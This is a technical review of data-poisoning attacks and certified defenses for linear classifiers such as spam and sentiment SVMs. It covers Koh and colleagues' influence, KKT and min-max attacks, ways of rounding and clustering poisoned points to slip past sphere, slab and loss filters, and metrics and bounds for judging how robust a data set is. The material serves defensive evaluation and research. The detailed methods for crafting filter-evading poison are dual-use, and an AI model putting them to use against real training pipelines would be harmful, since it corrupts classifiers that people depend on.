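The theorem assumes that the set of possible messages is convex, but word counts must be whole numbers. Averaging a message that contains a word once with one that doesn't contain it gives a count of 0.5, which no message can have. Koh and colleagues, like Steinhardt and colleagues before them, search over fractional counts and then round at random, so that a count of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise.

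As the previous section showed, rounding preserves the averages but increases the distance from the centroid. Rounding a count with fractional part u adds u(1 − u) to the expected squared distance. For example, a point with 5,000 word counts, each equal to 0.01, has squared length 5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5. After rounding, about 50 of the words appear once and the rest do not appear, so the expected squared length is 50. If the centroid is near zero, the point is now about ten times as far from it.

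Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for this by searching inside a smaller sphere than the filter's own, which excludes some usable points. If the filter accepts squared distances up to 60, the attacker would have to search below about 10 to leave room for the extra 50. That would rule out a message containing 50 different words once each, even though it needs no rounding and would pass the filter.

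Koh and colleagues instead limit the expected squared distance after rounding. Let q(x) be the expected square of a count x once it has been rounded:

| Count x | x² | q(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

The graph of q joins the squares of the whole numbers with straight lines, so

q(x) = max over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1).

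The attacker replaces the sphere condition with

(sum of q(x_i) over all words) − 2x·μ + ‖μ‖² ≤ r².

To turn this into a linear program, the attacker introduces a variable t_i for each word, requires t_i to be at least as large as every line that makes up q(x_i), and replaces q(x_i) with t_i in the condition. All the constraints are then linear. Finitely many lines are enough, and Koh and colleagues choose how many to use for each word based on the word's highest count in the data set.

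The condition controls the distance only on average. In the example with 5,000 features, the number of words in the rounded message has a standard deviation of about 7. If the squared radius were exactly 50, nearly half of the rounded messages would fall outside the sphere. The attacker can leave a small margin, or repeat the rounding until the point passes.

The new condition also removes the advantage of spreading tiny fractions over many words, because q grows in proportion to the fraction of a word, up to one. In practice the solutions are close to whole numbers, so rounding changes them little. On Enron, using the new condition increased the error the attacker could cause by a few percentage points.

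Koh and colleagues left open whether their improvements to the attack could also tighten the 2017 upper bounds, and this improvement can. Because q(x) equals x² for whole numbers, every real message inside the sphere meets the new condition, while many fractional points do not. A defender who searches this smaller set for the worst point therefore still gets a valid upper bound, and it is never higher than the bound with the ordinary sphere. In the previous section's example with 1,000 rare words, a fractional point could shift the classifier ten times as far as the best real review, but under the new condition no fractional point can shift it farther than that review does.

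Rounding also scatters the cluster. Two roundings of the same 5,000-feature point share half a word on average and lie about 10 apart, farther from each other than from the origin. To keep the points together, Koh and colleagues round fewer points and include each one two or three times. Three copies are too few to guarantee that a point passes a filter based on the fifth nearest neighbour, but Koh and colleagues found that the method worked well. A defender who deletes exact duplicates would remove half to two thirds of the poisoned points, unless the attacker changes a word or two in each copy.

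The loss filter may catch a few points, because the loss on a message can rise sharply if a count of 0.01 happens to become 1 for a word with a large weight.

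## Three attacks and the damage they did

Koh and colleagues used these ideas to build three attacks, which differ in how they handle the training step that links the poisoned points to the damage. The influence attack estimates how the trained model would change if a poisoned point moved slightly. The KKT attack starts from a bad model and solves for points that lead the learner to it. The min-max attack runs Algorithm 1 from the 2017 paper with one extra constraint.

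### The influence attack

Suppose the learner has trained a model θ̂ on the clean data and an initial set of poisoned points. The attacker wants to move a poisoned point x̃, with label ỹ, in the direction that raises the test loss fastest. The point affects the test loss only through the model, so the attacker must work out how the loss changes with the model and how the model changes with the point.

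The gradient g of the average test loss at θ̂ shows how the loss changes with the model. For the effect of the point on the model, the attacker uses the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at θ̂. It must also be zero at the new optimum after the point moves, so the change in θ̂ has to cancel whatever the move adds to that gradient. If H is the Hessian of the training loss (its matrix of second derivatives), then

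∂θ̂/∂x̃ = −H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃,

apart from a constant factor for the share of the training data at x̃. Combining this with g gives the direction in which to move the point:

∂(test loss)/∂x̃ = −gᵀH⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃.

Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function, which gives the attack its name. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the model on the clean and poisoned data.
2. Compute gᵀH⁻¹.
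3. Move each poisoned point a short way along its gradient.
4. Replace any point that has left the feasible set with the nearest feasible point.

Step 2 takes the most time. With Enron's 5,116 features, H has about 26 million entries, so the attack solves for the product iteratively instead of inverting the matrix. Labels can't change in small steps, so the attacker fixes them beforehand. Koh and colleagues use one location per class and put more copies in the smaller class. On Enron, where about 30% of the clean e-mails are spam, about 87 of the 124 poisoned points are labeled spam.

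The hinge loss causes a difficulty because it consists of two straight pieces, and its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the corner. H then contains only the regularisation term, λI. The gradient reduces to ỹg/λ for a poisoned point with a margin below 1, and to zero for one with a margin above 1. All the unfitted positive points would therefore move in the same direction, and a point that the model already fits would never move. Koh and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient with a smoothed loss,

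δ log(1 + exp((1 − yθ·x)/δ)),

which approaches the hinge loss as δ shrinks. The smoothed loss curves near a margin of 1, so clean points near the margin now contribute to H. The estimate then allows for the fact that some changes to the weights would quickly raise the loss on those points. The learner still trains with the ordinary hinge loss.

Earlier gradient attacks moved each poisoned point separately. Koh and colleagues added the projection in step 4 to one such attack, but it still raised the Enron error to only about 10%. In the 2022 journal version of the paper, they explain that the loss and SVD filters removed many of the attack's scattered points.

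### Decoy parameters

The KKT and min-max attacks start from decoy parameters θ_d, a model with high test error but low loss on the clean training data. If the decoy fit the clean data badly, another model would probably have a lower total loss even after the attacker added 3% poison, and the learner would choose that model instead.

To find a decoy, the attacker trains a model θ_c on the clean data and picks the test points with the highest loss. The attacker then flips their labels, adds r copies of each to the clean data and trains again. The flipped points push the new model towards misclassifying part of the test set. This raises the clean loss only slightly because θ_c already fits the chosen points badly. For example, a test point with a margin of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5 under its true label but only 0.5 under the flipped one.

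Koh and colleagues support this with a short calculation. Let D_flip be the set of flipped copies. Since θ_d minimises the total loss on the clean data and D_flip together, its total is no higher than that of θ_c. Its loss on D_flip can't be negative, so

clean loss of θ_d ≤ clean loss of θ_c + (|D_flip|/n) × (average loss of θ_c on D_flip).

On Enron, 100 flipped copies with an average loss of 1 can therefore raise the clean loss by at most 100/4,137, or 0.024.

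The paper is inconsistent about which points to flip. Its algorithm selects test points with a high loss under their true labels, as above, but the paper describes the experiments as using points with a high loss under their flipped labels, which are the ones θ_c classifies most confidently. The calculation gives a useful limit only for the algorithm's version, so that version is the better starting point for reimplementing the attack.

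Koh and colleagues generated 99 candidate decoys for Enron by varying the loss threshold and the number of copies. They dropped any candidate that had both lower test error and higher training loss than another, which left 48. For IMDB they kept 18. They ran the attack for each decoy and used the best result. The learner doesn't have to end up exactly at the decoy, and aiming for an unreachable decoy with high test error sometimes did more damage than reaching one with lower test error.

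### The KKT attack

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are equations that the solution of an optimisation problem must satisfy. Once the attacker has fixed a decoy, they replace the whole training step. The learner will choose θ_d if the gradient of the training loss is zero there. Let g_d be the average gradient of the hinge loss over the clean points at θ_d, which the attacker can compute in advance. Suppose the attacker places ε₊n positive copies at x̃₊ and ε₋n negative copies at x̃₋. The condition is then

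g_d − ε₊x̃₊ + ε₋x̃₋ + λθ_d = 0.

(Strictly, the last term should be (1 + ε)λθ_d, because the learner averages over the poisoned points too. At ε = 3% this hardly matters.)

The attack minimises the squared length of the left-hand side. Both points must be feasible, ε₊ and ε₋ must add up to ε, and the margins must satisfy

θ_d·x̃₊ ≤ 1 and −θ_d·x̃₋ ≤ 1.

The margin constraints keep each point on the sloping part of the hinge loss, where the gradient is −yx. Both published versions of the paper mistakenly print x̃₊ instead of x̃₋ in the second constraint. Code that copies the mistake leaves the negative point's margin unconstrained, so the solver may choose a negative point that has a margin above 1 and therefore no effect on training.

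The one-feature data set, with 50 points at +2 and 50 at −2, shows how this works. Let λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and take θ_d = −0.04, which misclassifies every clean point. Here g_d is −2. If all ten poisoned points are positive, the exact condition is

−2 − 0.1x̃₊ − 0.0044 = 0,

which gives x̃₊ = −20.04. Its margin under the decoy is 0.8, so it meets the constraint, and ten copies of it make the learner choose −0.04. If the filter accepts only points within 3 of their centroid, x̃₊ can go no lower than −1. The left-hand side then gets no closer to zero than −1.9, so this decoy is out of reach.

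For fixed ε₊ and ε₋ the problem is convex, and a standard solver finds the best points quickly. Koh and colleagues try seven ways of splitting the points between the classes, from all positive to all negative, and keep the one that causes the highest test error.

The decoy also helps against the loss filter, which depends on the trained model. The attacker doesn't know that model in advance but expects it to be close to θ_d. The attacker can therefore require the poisoned points to have a low loss under θ_d, whereas the influence attack relies on clustering alone.

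### The min-max attack

Algorithm 1 repeatedly adds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model. At small budgets the learner may never fit these points, and the loss filter is likely to remove them. Koh and colleagues fix both problems by allowing only points that satisfy

max(0, 1 − yθ_d·x) ≤ τ.

The attacker still picks the point with the highest loss under the current model, but only from points that the decoy fits well. The learner can then reduce its loss on the poison by moving towards the decoy, which adds little to its loss on the clean data. All the experiments used a cap τ of 0.25, and the results were fairly robust to this choice.

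The earlier two-dimensional example shows the difference. All the clean points are at (2, 0) or (−2, 0), the sphere has radius 3, there is no slab, and ε = 0.1. Without a cap, the positive point with the highest loss under θ = (0.5, 0) is (−1, 0), with a loss of 1.5. Ten copies of it leave the model unchanged, because fitting them would raise the loss on the clean points too much.

Suppose the attacker now caps each poisoned point's loss at 0.25 under the decoy (0.5, 0.5), which has zero loss on the clean data. The worst positive point becomes (−0.36, 1.86), with a loss of only 1.18 under the current model. But the learner can fit ten copies of this point and still fit every clean point. The smallest weights that do so are (0.5, 0.63), which tilt the decision boundary by about 52 degrees. The new boundary still separates the two clean clusters, but if real data spread out in the second coordinate,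 it would misclassify many points.

The min-max attack chooses a label at every step, so it doesn't need to search over the split between classes. This makes it practical for problems with many classes. It also works with non-convex feasible sets, as long as the attacker can find the worst point. However, it uses the training loss to approximate the test loss, so it only works for indiscriminate attacks. The influence and KKT attacks can also target specific test examples.

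The ceiling from a capped run is not a certified bound, because the cap excludes points that the filter would accept and that another attacker might use.

### How far the error rose

Koh and colleagues tested budgets from 0.5% to 3% against each of the five filters separately, using the 5% rule. They scored each attack by the lowest error it caused with any one of the filters in place.

The table shows the test errors at ε = 3%. The results with an unknown test set come from the journal version, where the attacker optimised against the clean training data instead.

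| Attack | Enron | Enron, test set unknown | Time to reach 17% on Enron | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.9% | | | 11.9% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes | too slow to run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

In these runs, the attacker fitted the filter once, to the clean data. The paper also reports higher errors for the influence attack on Enron when the filter was refitted after each round. The error was then 13% at ε = 1%, and at ε = 3% the paper gives 21% in one place and 23% in another.

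Koh and colleagues ran all three attacks on two processor cores, with a graphics card added for the influence attack, and timed them with only the sphere filter in place. The min-max attack used a single decoy, which raised the error directly to 23.0% in 28 minutes. The KKT attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, but a full search over 48 decoys and seven splits requires solving 336 convex problems. A defender can still run the KKT attack first for a quick answer, then run the slower min-max attack, which did slightly more damage on both text data sets.

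The cap on loss made a large difference. Without it, the min-max attack reached only 10.0% on Enron, even with the improved rounding, because the loss filter removed its points. A defender who uses only a sphere and a slab would not have that protection.

Control over the features matters too. Koh and colleagues tried an attack that copies real test points and flips their labels, choosing points with a high loss under the clean model and a low loss under the poisoned one. It raised the error on Enron by only 2 percentage points, even though it had to pass just the sphere filter.

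On Dogfish and MNIST-1-7, Koh and colleagues report results only for the influence attack. It raised the Dogfish error from 1% to 5% at ε = 1% and to 8% at ε = 3%, but had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. The ten-class version of MNIST was more vulnerable than MNIST-1-7. With 3% poison, the min-max attack raised its error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the sphere filter.

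The 8% figure for Dogfish may overstate the harm to new photographs, because the attacker knew the 600 test images. Suya and colleagues attacked the same data without a filter and found severe overfitting to the test set. At ε = 3%, test error rose to 31.8%, but error on the clean training data rose to only 6.5%. An attacker without the test images would probably have done much less damage.

None of the attacks is necessarily the strongest possible. In tests without filters, Suya and colleagues found that several of them did less damage on Enron at higher poisoning budgets. Under mild conditions, an optimal attack's damage can't fall as the budget grows. A defender should therefore test several budgets below the assumed maximum and keep the worst result.

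### What each filter contributed

The sphere filter was essential, since it limits how far away a poisoned point can be. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every data set. This mattered most on the image data, where the error was lower to begin with. At ε = 1%, the influence attack raised the error to 4% on MNIST-1-7 without the slab, but had almost no effect with it. On Dogfish, the error reached 8% without the slab and 5% with it.

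The loss filter also lowered the Enron error by a few points by catching badly rounded e-mails. Koh and colleagues report that the attacks would have been just as effective without the nearest-neighbour and SVD filters.

These results come from one filter at a time, whereas a defender would probably use the sphere and slab together. Suya and colleagues tested that combination and took the best attack in each case:

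| Data set | Budget | Error added without filters | Error added with both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 7.7 points | 1.0 point |
| Dogfish | 3% | 8.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Enron | 3% | 31.9 points | 25.6 points |

The two filters together prevented most of the damage on MNIST-1-7 and half of it on Dogfish, but only a fifth on Enron. The final Enron error with both filters was 28.8%, higher than in any of the 2018 attacks. Part of the difference may come from the rules for valid points. Suya and colleagues limited each word count to the range found in the data, which by itself would allow fractional counts.

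### Stronger regularisation can help the attacker

Regularisation limits how much any single training point can change the model, so it seems like a natural defense. Koh and colleagues tested this on Enron by varying the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9 while the attacker still assumed 0.09.

With the sphere filter, the error generally rose as λ increased. This filter doesn't depend on the trained model, so it removed the same points at every λ, and the higher error must come from how the learner responded to the remaining points. Koh and colleagues suggest that a strongly regularised model can't fit both the clean and the poisoned points well, and that the test error rises when it fits the clean points badly.

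For example, suppose there are 50 clean positive points at (1, 0), 50 clean negative points at (−1, 0), and three poisoned points at (0, 28) with label +1. The clean points are close to the boundary, so the model needs a weight of 1 on the first feature to bring their loss to zero. The poisoned points are so far out along the second feature that a weight of 1/28 on it is enough to bring their loss to zero.

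With λ = 0.5, training produces exactly these weights, and the boundary tilts by only 2 degrees. A stronger penalty shrinks the large, useful weight first. The tilt is 10 degrees at λ = 5 and 40 degrees at λ = 25.

However, weak regularisation doesn't stop every attack. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack fell below 10% with the sphere filter in place, but the min-max attack still reached 22%.

Stronger regularisation sometimes helped the loss filter because it changed the model, and with it the poisoned points' losses, so some of them no longer passed. But the min-max attack initially became more effective against this filter as λ rose above 0.09, probably because its cap of 0.25 left more room for error than the KKT attack's threshold did.

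The effect may not hold on other data. Koh and colleagues note that Demontis and colleagues found the opposite in 2019, when attacks on image classifiers worked better if the defender used less regularisation. Those experiments used no filters and had few training points relative to the number of features, with 500 images in one case. A model trained on so little data can easily overfit, and regularisation reduces overfitting.

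Koh and colleagues suggest that defenders might use less regularisation than they otherwise would. But the 2017 bound requires a tight limit on the weights. A defender who relies on both a bound and an attack test should run them at the same regularisation strength, and try several strengths before choosing one.

### When the attacker guesses the learner wrong

An attacker who doesn't know the test set does less damage, but the min-max attack still raised the error on Enron to 19.0%. The error from the influence attack dropped the most, from 18.3% to 10.9%, because that attack directly optimises the loss on the test set. The other two attacks use the test set mainly to find decoys.

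Koh and colleagues also changed the defender's training method without telling the attacker. In one test, the defender made a single pass through the data with stochastic gradient descent, which stops short of the exact minimum. In another, the defender used logistic loss instead of hinge loss. All three attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage.

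So the loss filter is more useful when the attacker is wrong about the model. A defender can't rely on this, because the attacker can allow for the uncertainty by setting a lower cap. Keeping the learner secret doesn't help the sphere and slab filters in the same way, since they select points only by position.

### Which defenses the attacks broke

At the 5% setting, the attacks broke all five filters on Enron and IMDB. With 3% poison, the error rose about eightfold on Enron and more than doubled on IMDB. These results don't contradict the 2017 bounds, which did not guarantee low loss on either data set.

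The attacks also did not refute the low bounds on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. Those bounds apply to an oracle filter that combines a sphere and a slab, whereas the 2018 filters were fitted, had looser thresholds and ran one at a time. Refuting a bound would require points that pass the original filter, stay within the budget and raise the training loss above U*, and none of the 2018 experiments tried to find such points.

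The difference in filters matters most for Dogfish. The 2018 attack reached 8% with 3% poison, while no 2017 attack on the oracle filter exceeded 4%, even with 30% poison. The looser filters in 2018 probably explain part of the gap, and overfitting to the known test set may explain some of the rest.

The looser thresholds may also explain some of the increase in error on IMDB, from 23% in the 2017 paper to 29% in the 2018 one. The comparison on Enron is fairer because both versions of the min-max attack were tested against the same filters. Capping the loss raised the error there from 10.0% to 23.7%.

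Suya and colleagues criticise both the 2017 and 2018 evaluations for generating some invalid poisoned points, but they don't specify which ones. This criticism is unlikely to overturn the 2018 results on Enron and IMDB, because Koh and colleagues rounded the word counts to non-negative whole numbers before training. The attack had almost no effect on MNIST-1-7 anyway.

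## Telling in advance which data sets the filters can protect

With similar filters in place, poisoning barely harmed the MNIST-1-7 classifier, but 3% poison badly damaged the Enron spam classifier. A defender can tell which case a new data set resembles by computing a bound on the loss and running attacks. A quicker first check is to compare how far apart the classes are in the clean data with how far a poisoned point can stray and still pass the filter.

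### When poison reverses the weights

Take one feature, no constant term, and clean classes with centroids at +m and −m. The attacker adds εn points at −R with label +1. At θ = 0 every point has a margin of zero. Raising θ slightly from there lowers the clean loss at a rate of m and raises the poisoned loss at a rate of εR, both per clean point. Because the training loss is convex, the learner picks a negative weight exactly when

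εR > m.

The rule holds no matter how widely the clean points spread around their centroids, since only their average affects the slope at zero. L2 regularisation doesn't change the rule either, because the penalty is flat at zero.

Suppose m = 0.5, every clean point sits at its centroid, and a sphere filter has a radius of 3. The filter accepts positive points as far out as −2.5, so R = 2.5 and the critical budget is 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the poison leaves the weight at 2. At ε = 0.3 the weight drops to −0.4 and the classifier gets every clean point wrong. A slab that extends less than 0.5 from each centroid would prevent this at any budget, because no accepted positive point could lie below zero.

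A similar rule works with many features. Let v be the average of yx over the clean points, and suppose the poison makes the average over all the data point the opposite way. The learner's weights θ̂ have a lower training loss than zero weights, and convexity then implies that θ̂·v cannot be positive. But θ̂·v is the average clean margin, so the average clean hinge loss is at least 1. If the centroids lie D apart on opposite sides of the origin, at equal distances from it, a sphere of radius r permits this attack when

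ε(r − D/2) > D/2.

### Why more features help the attacker

If each of d independent features has a standard deviation of 1, the radius r has to be about √d. If the features are also Gaussian, a tighter radius gains the defender very little, because clean points hardly differ in their distance from the centroid. *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, states that the squared distance rarely differs from d by more than a few multiples of √d. With 784 features, a sphere that keeps 95% of the clean points has a radius of 29.2, and one that keeps only 5% has a radius of 26.8. Discarding 95% of the clean points instead of 5% would therefore reduce the distance a poisoned point can lie from the centroid by only 8%.

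With centroids 4 apart and a 3% budget, the rule above requires a radius of about 69. A typical clean point lies that far from its centroid when the data has roughly 4,700 features. With more features than that, a sphere alone cannot stop the attacker from reversing the average.

A slab can stop it, but the attacker can still move the poison in directions the slab doesn't measure. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, a textbook chapter, describes the hard case for any distance filter, in which the outliers lie about √d from the mean, like ordinary points, but all in roughly the same direction (d is the number of features). Together they shift the mean by an amount proportional to √d, whereas outliers in random directions would largely cancel out. Poison equal to 3% of the clean points in its class moves the centroid by 0.8 standard deviations with MNIST-1-7's 784 features,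 and by 8.7 with IMDB's 89,527.

If an SVM is regularised strongly enough to keep every margin below 1, its weights are proportional to the average of yx, so such a shift in the centroids also shifts the weights. Suppose the true centroids are 4 standard deviations apart and the poison lies at right angles to the line between them. Without the poison, the error is 2.3%. The poison raises it to 2.5% with 784 features and to about 20% with 89,527. A slab filter that uses the true centroids gives this poison a score of zero.

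Word counts are far from Gaussian, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the damage on IMDB. The harm also does not have to grow with d. The Washington notes describe estimators of a Gaussian mean whose error is proportional to ε in any number of dimensions, so the √d factor is a weakness of filters that judge each point by its distance. Steinhardt (2018), in *Robust learning*, identified a general condition, resilience, under which robust learning is possible in principle. A data set is resilient if deleting any small fraction of its points barely moves its mean.

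### Three measurements on clean data

Suya and colleagues (2023) worked out the best attack for a simple case. The data have one feature, and both classes are Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Poisoned points can lie anywhere between −u and u. The classifier has a constant term, but its weight must be +1 or −1. They proved that the attacker needs only two kinds of point, −u with label +1 and u with label −1, in the right proportions.

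The attack then has one of two outcomes. If u is large enough, the weight flips, and the new error is 100% minus the old one. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the boundary, by an amount that doesn't depend on u. For classes at ±2 with a standard deviation of 1 and a 3% budget, the formulas put the dividing line at about u = 96. Below it, the best attack raises the error from 2.28% to 2.36%. Above it, the error is 97.7%. (A learner free to choose any weight is easier to flip, because it can settle on a small negative weight. By the rule εR > m, a reach of 67 is enough.)

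For data with many features, Suya and colleagues train a classifier on clean data and project everything onto its weights w. They then measure three quantities:

- Separation (Sep) is the distance between the projected class means.
- Spread (SD) is the standard deviation of the projected points within the classes.
- Size is the difference between the highest and lowest values of w·x in the feasible set.

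The length of w varies between data sets, so the comparison uses the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. High ratios should indicate robustness. In the one-feature case with a feasible range from −R to R, Sep/Size equals m/R, and the weight changes sign when that ratio falls below ε.

Their Theorem 5.7 connects these quantities to the error under the best attack with a budget of ε. For the hinge loss, it says

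error ≤ clean loss + ε(1 + Size).

The theorem's bound is a simplified version of the ceiling U(θ), evaluated at the clean classifier. It is looser because Size combines the two labels. With clean points at ±2, a filter radius of 3 and ε = 0.1, the feasible points run from −5 to 5, so Size is 5 at θ = 0.5 and the theorem gives 0.6. Using the exact worst loss instead gives 0.15. A defender who can compute U(θ) should use it, but the theorem helps explain why the ratios might matter.

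Suya and colleagues then ran the strongest known attacks on linear SVMs with no filter and a 3% budget:

| Data set | Clean error | Error added | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
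| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of e-mails nearest the clean decision boundary. The paper gives 8.7 points for Dogfish in another table.

Clean error is evidently a poor predictor of damage. Attacks do the most damage on filtered Enron, which has the lowest clean error, and little on Adult, which has the highest. Sep/SD and Sep/Size are much better predictors. They also fit IMDB, which Suya and colleagues did not attack because the computation was too slow. IMDB has a Sep/SD of 2.57 and a Sep/Size of 0.002, and the 2018 attacks more than doubled the error on it.

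However, the evidence is mostly correlational, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge. The table's seven rows come from only four sources. Its ratios also cover only the test points that the clean model classifies correctly. Suya and colleagues reason, sensibly, that poison can add errors only on those points. But a defender who measured all the test points would have misjudged Adult, because its Sep/SD would be 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although poison does a tenth as much damage to Adult.

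Enron also fits the Gaussian theory poorly. If its projected classes were Gaussian, a Sep/SD of 1.18 would imply a clean error of about 28%, but the actual clean error is 2.9%. Much of the spread must come from e-mails far from the boundary on the correct side.

Two experiments on MNIST-1-7 come closer to establishing a cause. In the first, Suya and colleagues let poisoned pixels exceed their normal maximum of 1 and changed nothing else. As the maximum rose to 10, Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02 and the added error rose steadily from 2.4 to 15.6 points, which is good evidence that the size of the feasible set matters. In the second, they replaced points far from the boundary with copies of points near it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the added error rose to 8.1 points, but Sep/Size fell as well, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

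A defender can sometimes improve the ratios by changing the features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Better networks gave higher ratios and less added error, with a correlation of −0.98 between the added error and each ratio. When they removed trucks and ships from the networks' training data, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. Changing the features helps only if the networks that produce them are free of poison.

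### What the filters change

Sphere and slab filters shrink the feasible set, so they should raise Sep/Size. Suya and colleagues measured how much, using both filters together:

| Data set and budget | Clean error, without → with filters | Sep/Size, without → with filters | Sep/SD | Share of damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, 10% | 1.2% → 2.4% | 0.23 → 0.43 | 6.25 | 87% |
| Dogfish, 3% | 0.8% → 1.2% | 0.05 → 0.12 | 5.14 | 51% |
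| Enron, 3% | 2.9% → 3.2% | 0.01 → 0.11 | 1.18 | 20% |

The filters raised Enron's Sep/Size about elevenfold, but poison still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters. On MNIST-1-7, the filters less than doubled the ratio but prevented most of the damage. After filtering, Dogfish and Enron have almost the same Sep/Size, but poison does about six times as much damage to Enron.

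Sep/Size therefore cannot be the whole explanation. It measures how far the attacker can move points only along the clean classifier's weight vector, and a slab can sharply reduce that distance while leaving the attacker free to move points in perpendicular directions. Sep/SD, which the filters barely change, distinguishes Dogfish from Enron much better. A defender should be wary of a data set with a low Sep/SD even if the filters produce a fairly high Sep/Size.

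Sep/Size also depends on the choice of w. When Suya and colleagues replaced the clean weights with those that minimise the upper bound, Sep/Size without filters rose from 0.23 to 0.52 on MNIST-1-7 and from 0.05 to 0.19 on Dogfish. MNIST-1-7 still had the higher value, but a cut-off chosen for one kind of weights would be wrong for the other.

### How much poison a given model requires

Another approach fixes a harmful model and calculates how many points an attacker would need to produce it. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proved a lower bound on that number. Let θ_p be the harmful model and θ any model with a lower loss on the clean data. The learner will choose θ_p only if the poison makes up the difference, and each poisoned point can contribute only so much. Leaving out regularisation, the attacker needs at least

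[L(θ_p; D_c) − L(θ; D_c)] / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ_p; x, y)]

points. Any θ gives a valid lower bound, so the defender can try many and keep the highest.

In the data set with 100 clean points at ±2, if poison can reach −28, the harmful model θ_p = −1/28 has a clean loss of 107.1, while θ = 0.5 has none. A positive point at −28 has a loss of 15 under θ and zero under θ_p. The attacker therefore needs at least 107.1/15 = 7.14 points, which rounds up to eight, and eight are enough to flip the classifier. A filter raises this minimum by reducing the denominator, which is the largest difference in loss between the two models that a poisoned point can produce. If poison can reach only −1, the corresponding model is θ_p = −1, and the bound is 300/1.5 = 200 points, twice the number of clean ones.

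The 2020 paper compares this bound with the number of points its own attack needed. The results below are for linear SVMs without filters, with each number also given as a share of the clean training set:

| Data set | Target error | Lower bound | Points used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 5% | 874 (6.7%) | 1,737 (13.4%) |
| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 3,850 (29.6%) | 5,458 (42.0%) |
| Dogfish | 10% | 15 (0.8%) | 32 (1.8%) |
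| Dogfish | 30% | 83 (4.6%) | 169 (9.4%) |

The data sets differ greatly, but each lower bound applies only to the model that the attack produced. A different model with the same error might take fewer poisoned points to produce, so 874 may not be the minimum number needed for 5% error on MNIST-1-7.

The attack is useful for testing. At each step it adds the point whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target model. It performed about as well as the KKT attack on SVMs and far better on logistic regression. With 181 poisoned points on Dogfish, it cut the accuracy of logistic regression to 72.5%, compared with 99.5% under the KKT attack.

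Lu and colleagues derived a threshold that can be computed without searching for a comparison model. An attacker can reach a model w only if the poisoned gradients cancel the clean ones at w, including along the direction of w. Under the hinge loss, a point with margin t below 1 contributes −t in that direction, and a point with a higher margin contributes nothing. A poisoned point can therefore contribute no less than −1. If q is the average contribution of the clean points, the attacker needs ε ≥ q. For logistic regression the lowest contribution is about −0.28, so the attacker needs ε ≥ q/0.28.

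In the example with m = 0.5, the model w = −0.4 gives every clean point a margin of −0.2, so the attacker needs ε ≥ 0.2, which matches the flip rule. The model w = −0.04 misclassifies the same points and seems to require only ε ≥ 0.02, but its poison would have to lie at −25. If the filter stops poison at −2.5, each poisoned point has a margin of at most 0.1 under this model and contributes at best −0.1, so the attacker again needs ε ≥ 0.2. The threshold remains a necessary condition when a filter restricts the poison, but it can be far too low unless the defender includes the filter in the calculation.

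Protection also depends on the loss. In least-squares regression with unrestricted data, a single point's contribution has no lower limit, so an attacker with any positive budget can reach any model.

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on a small two-feature data set, using target models that got every point wrong. Their attack reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to zero once the budget reached the threshold. In higher dimensions, the attack needed a budget further above the threshold, probably because the optimisation was harder.

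A data set can be vulnerable even when the attacker's budget is below the threshold for one particular harmful model. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, the multi-class formula shows that reaching one target model requires a budget ε of at least 0.29. An attack aimed at that model still cut accuracy by 23 percentage points at ε = 0.03 and by 64 at ε = 0.1. Those figures are for poisoned images with unrestricted pixel values. When pixel values were limited to the range of the clean data, accuracy still fell by 11 and 27 points. A defender has to rule out every harmful model at once, which a certified bound does for a fixed filter.

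Recent work has mostly applied these ideas to other kinds of poisoning. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that calculating exactly how robust a data set is to an attack on one test point is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, and computes lower and upper bounds instead. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses the threshold of Lu and colleagues to estimate which test points are easiest to attack.

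Two papers from 2026 study backdoors, where the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training points and changes their labels. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses these attacks on two-class Gaussian data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses the same kind of data to calculate how strong the trigger must be for a given share of poisoned points. The flip rule describes a similar trade-off for indiscriminate attacks, since halving the budget doubles the distance the poison has to reach.

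### Learning one example at a time

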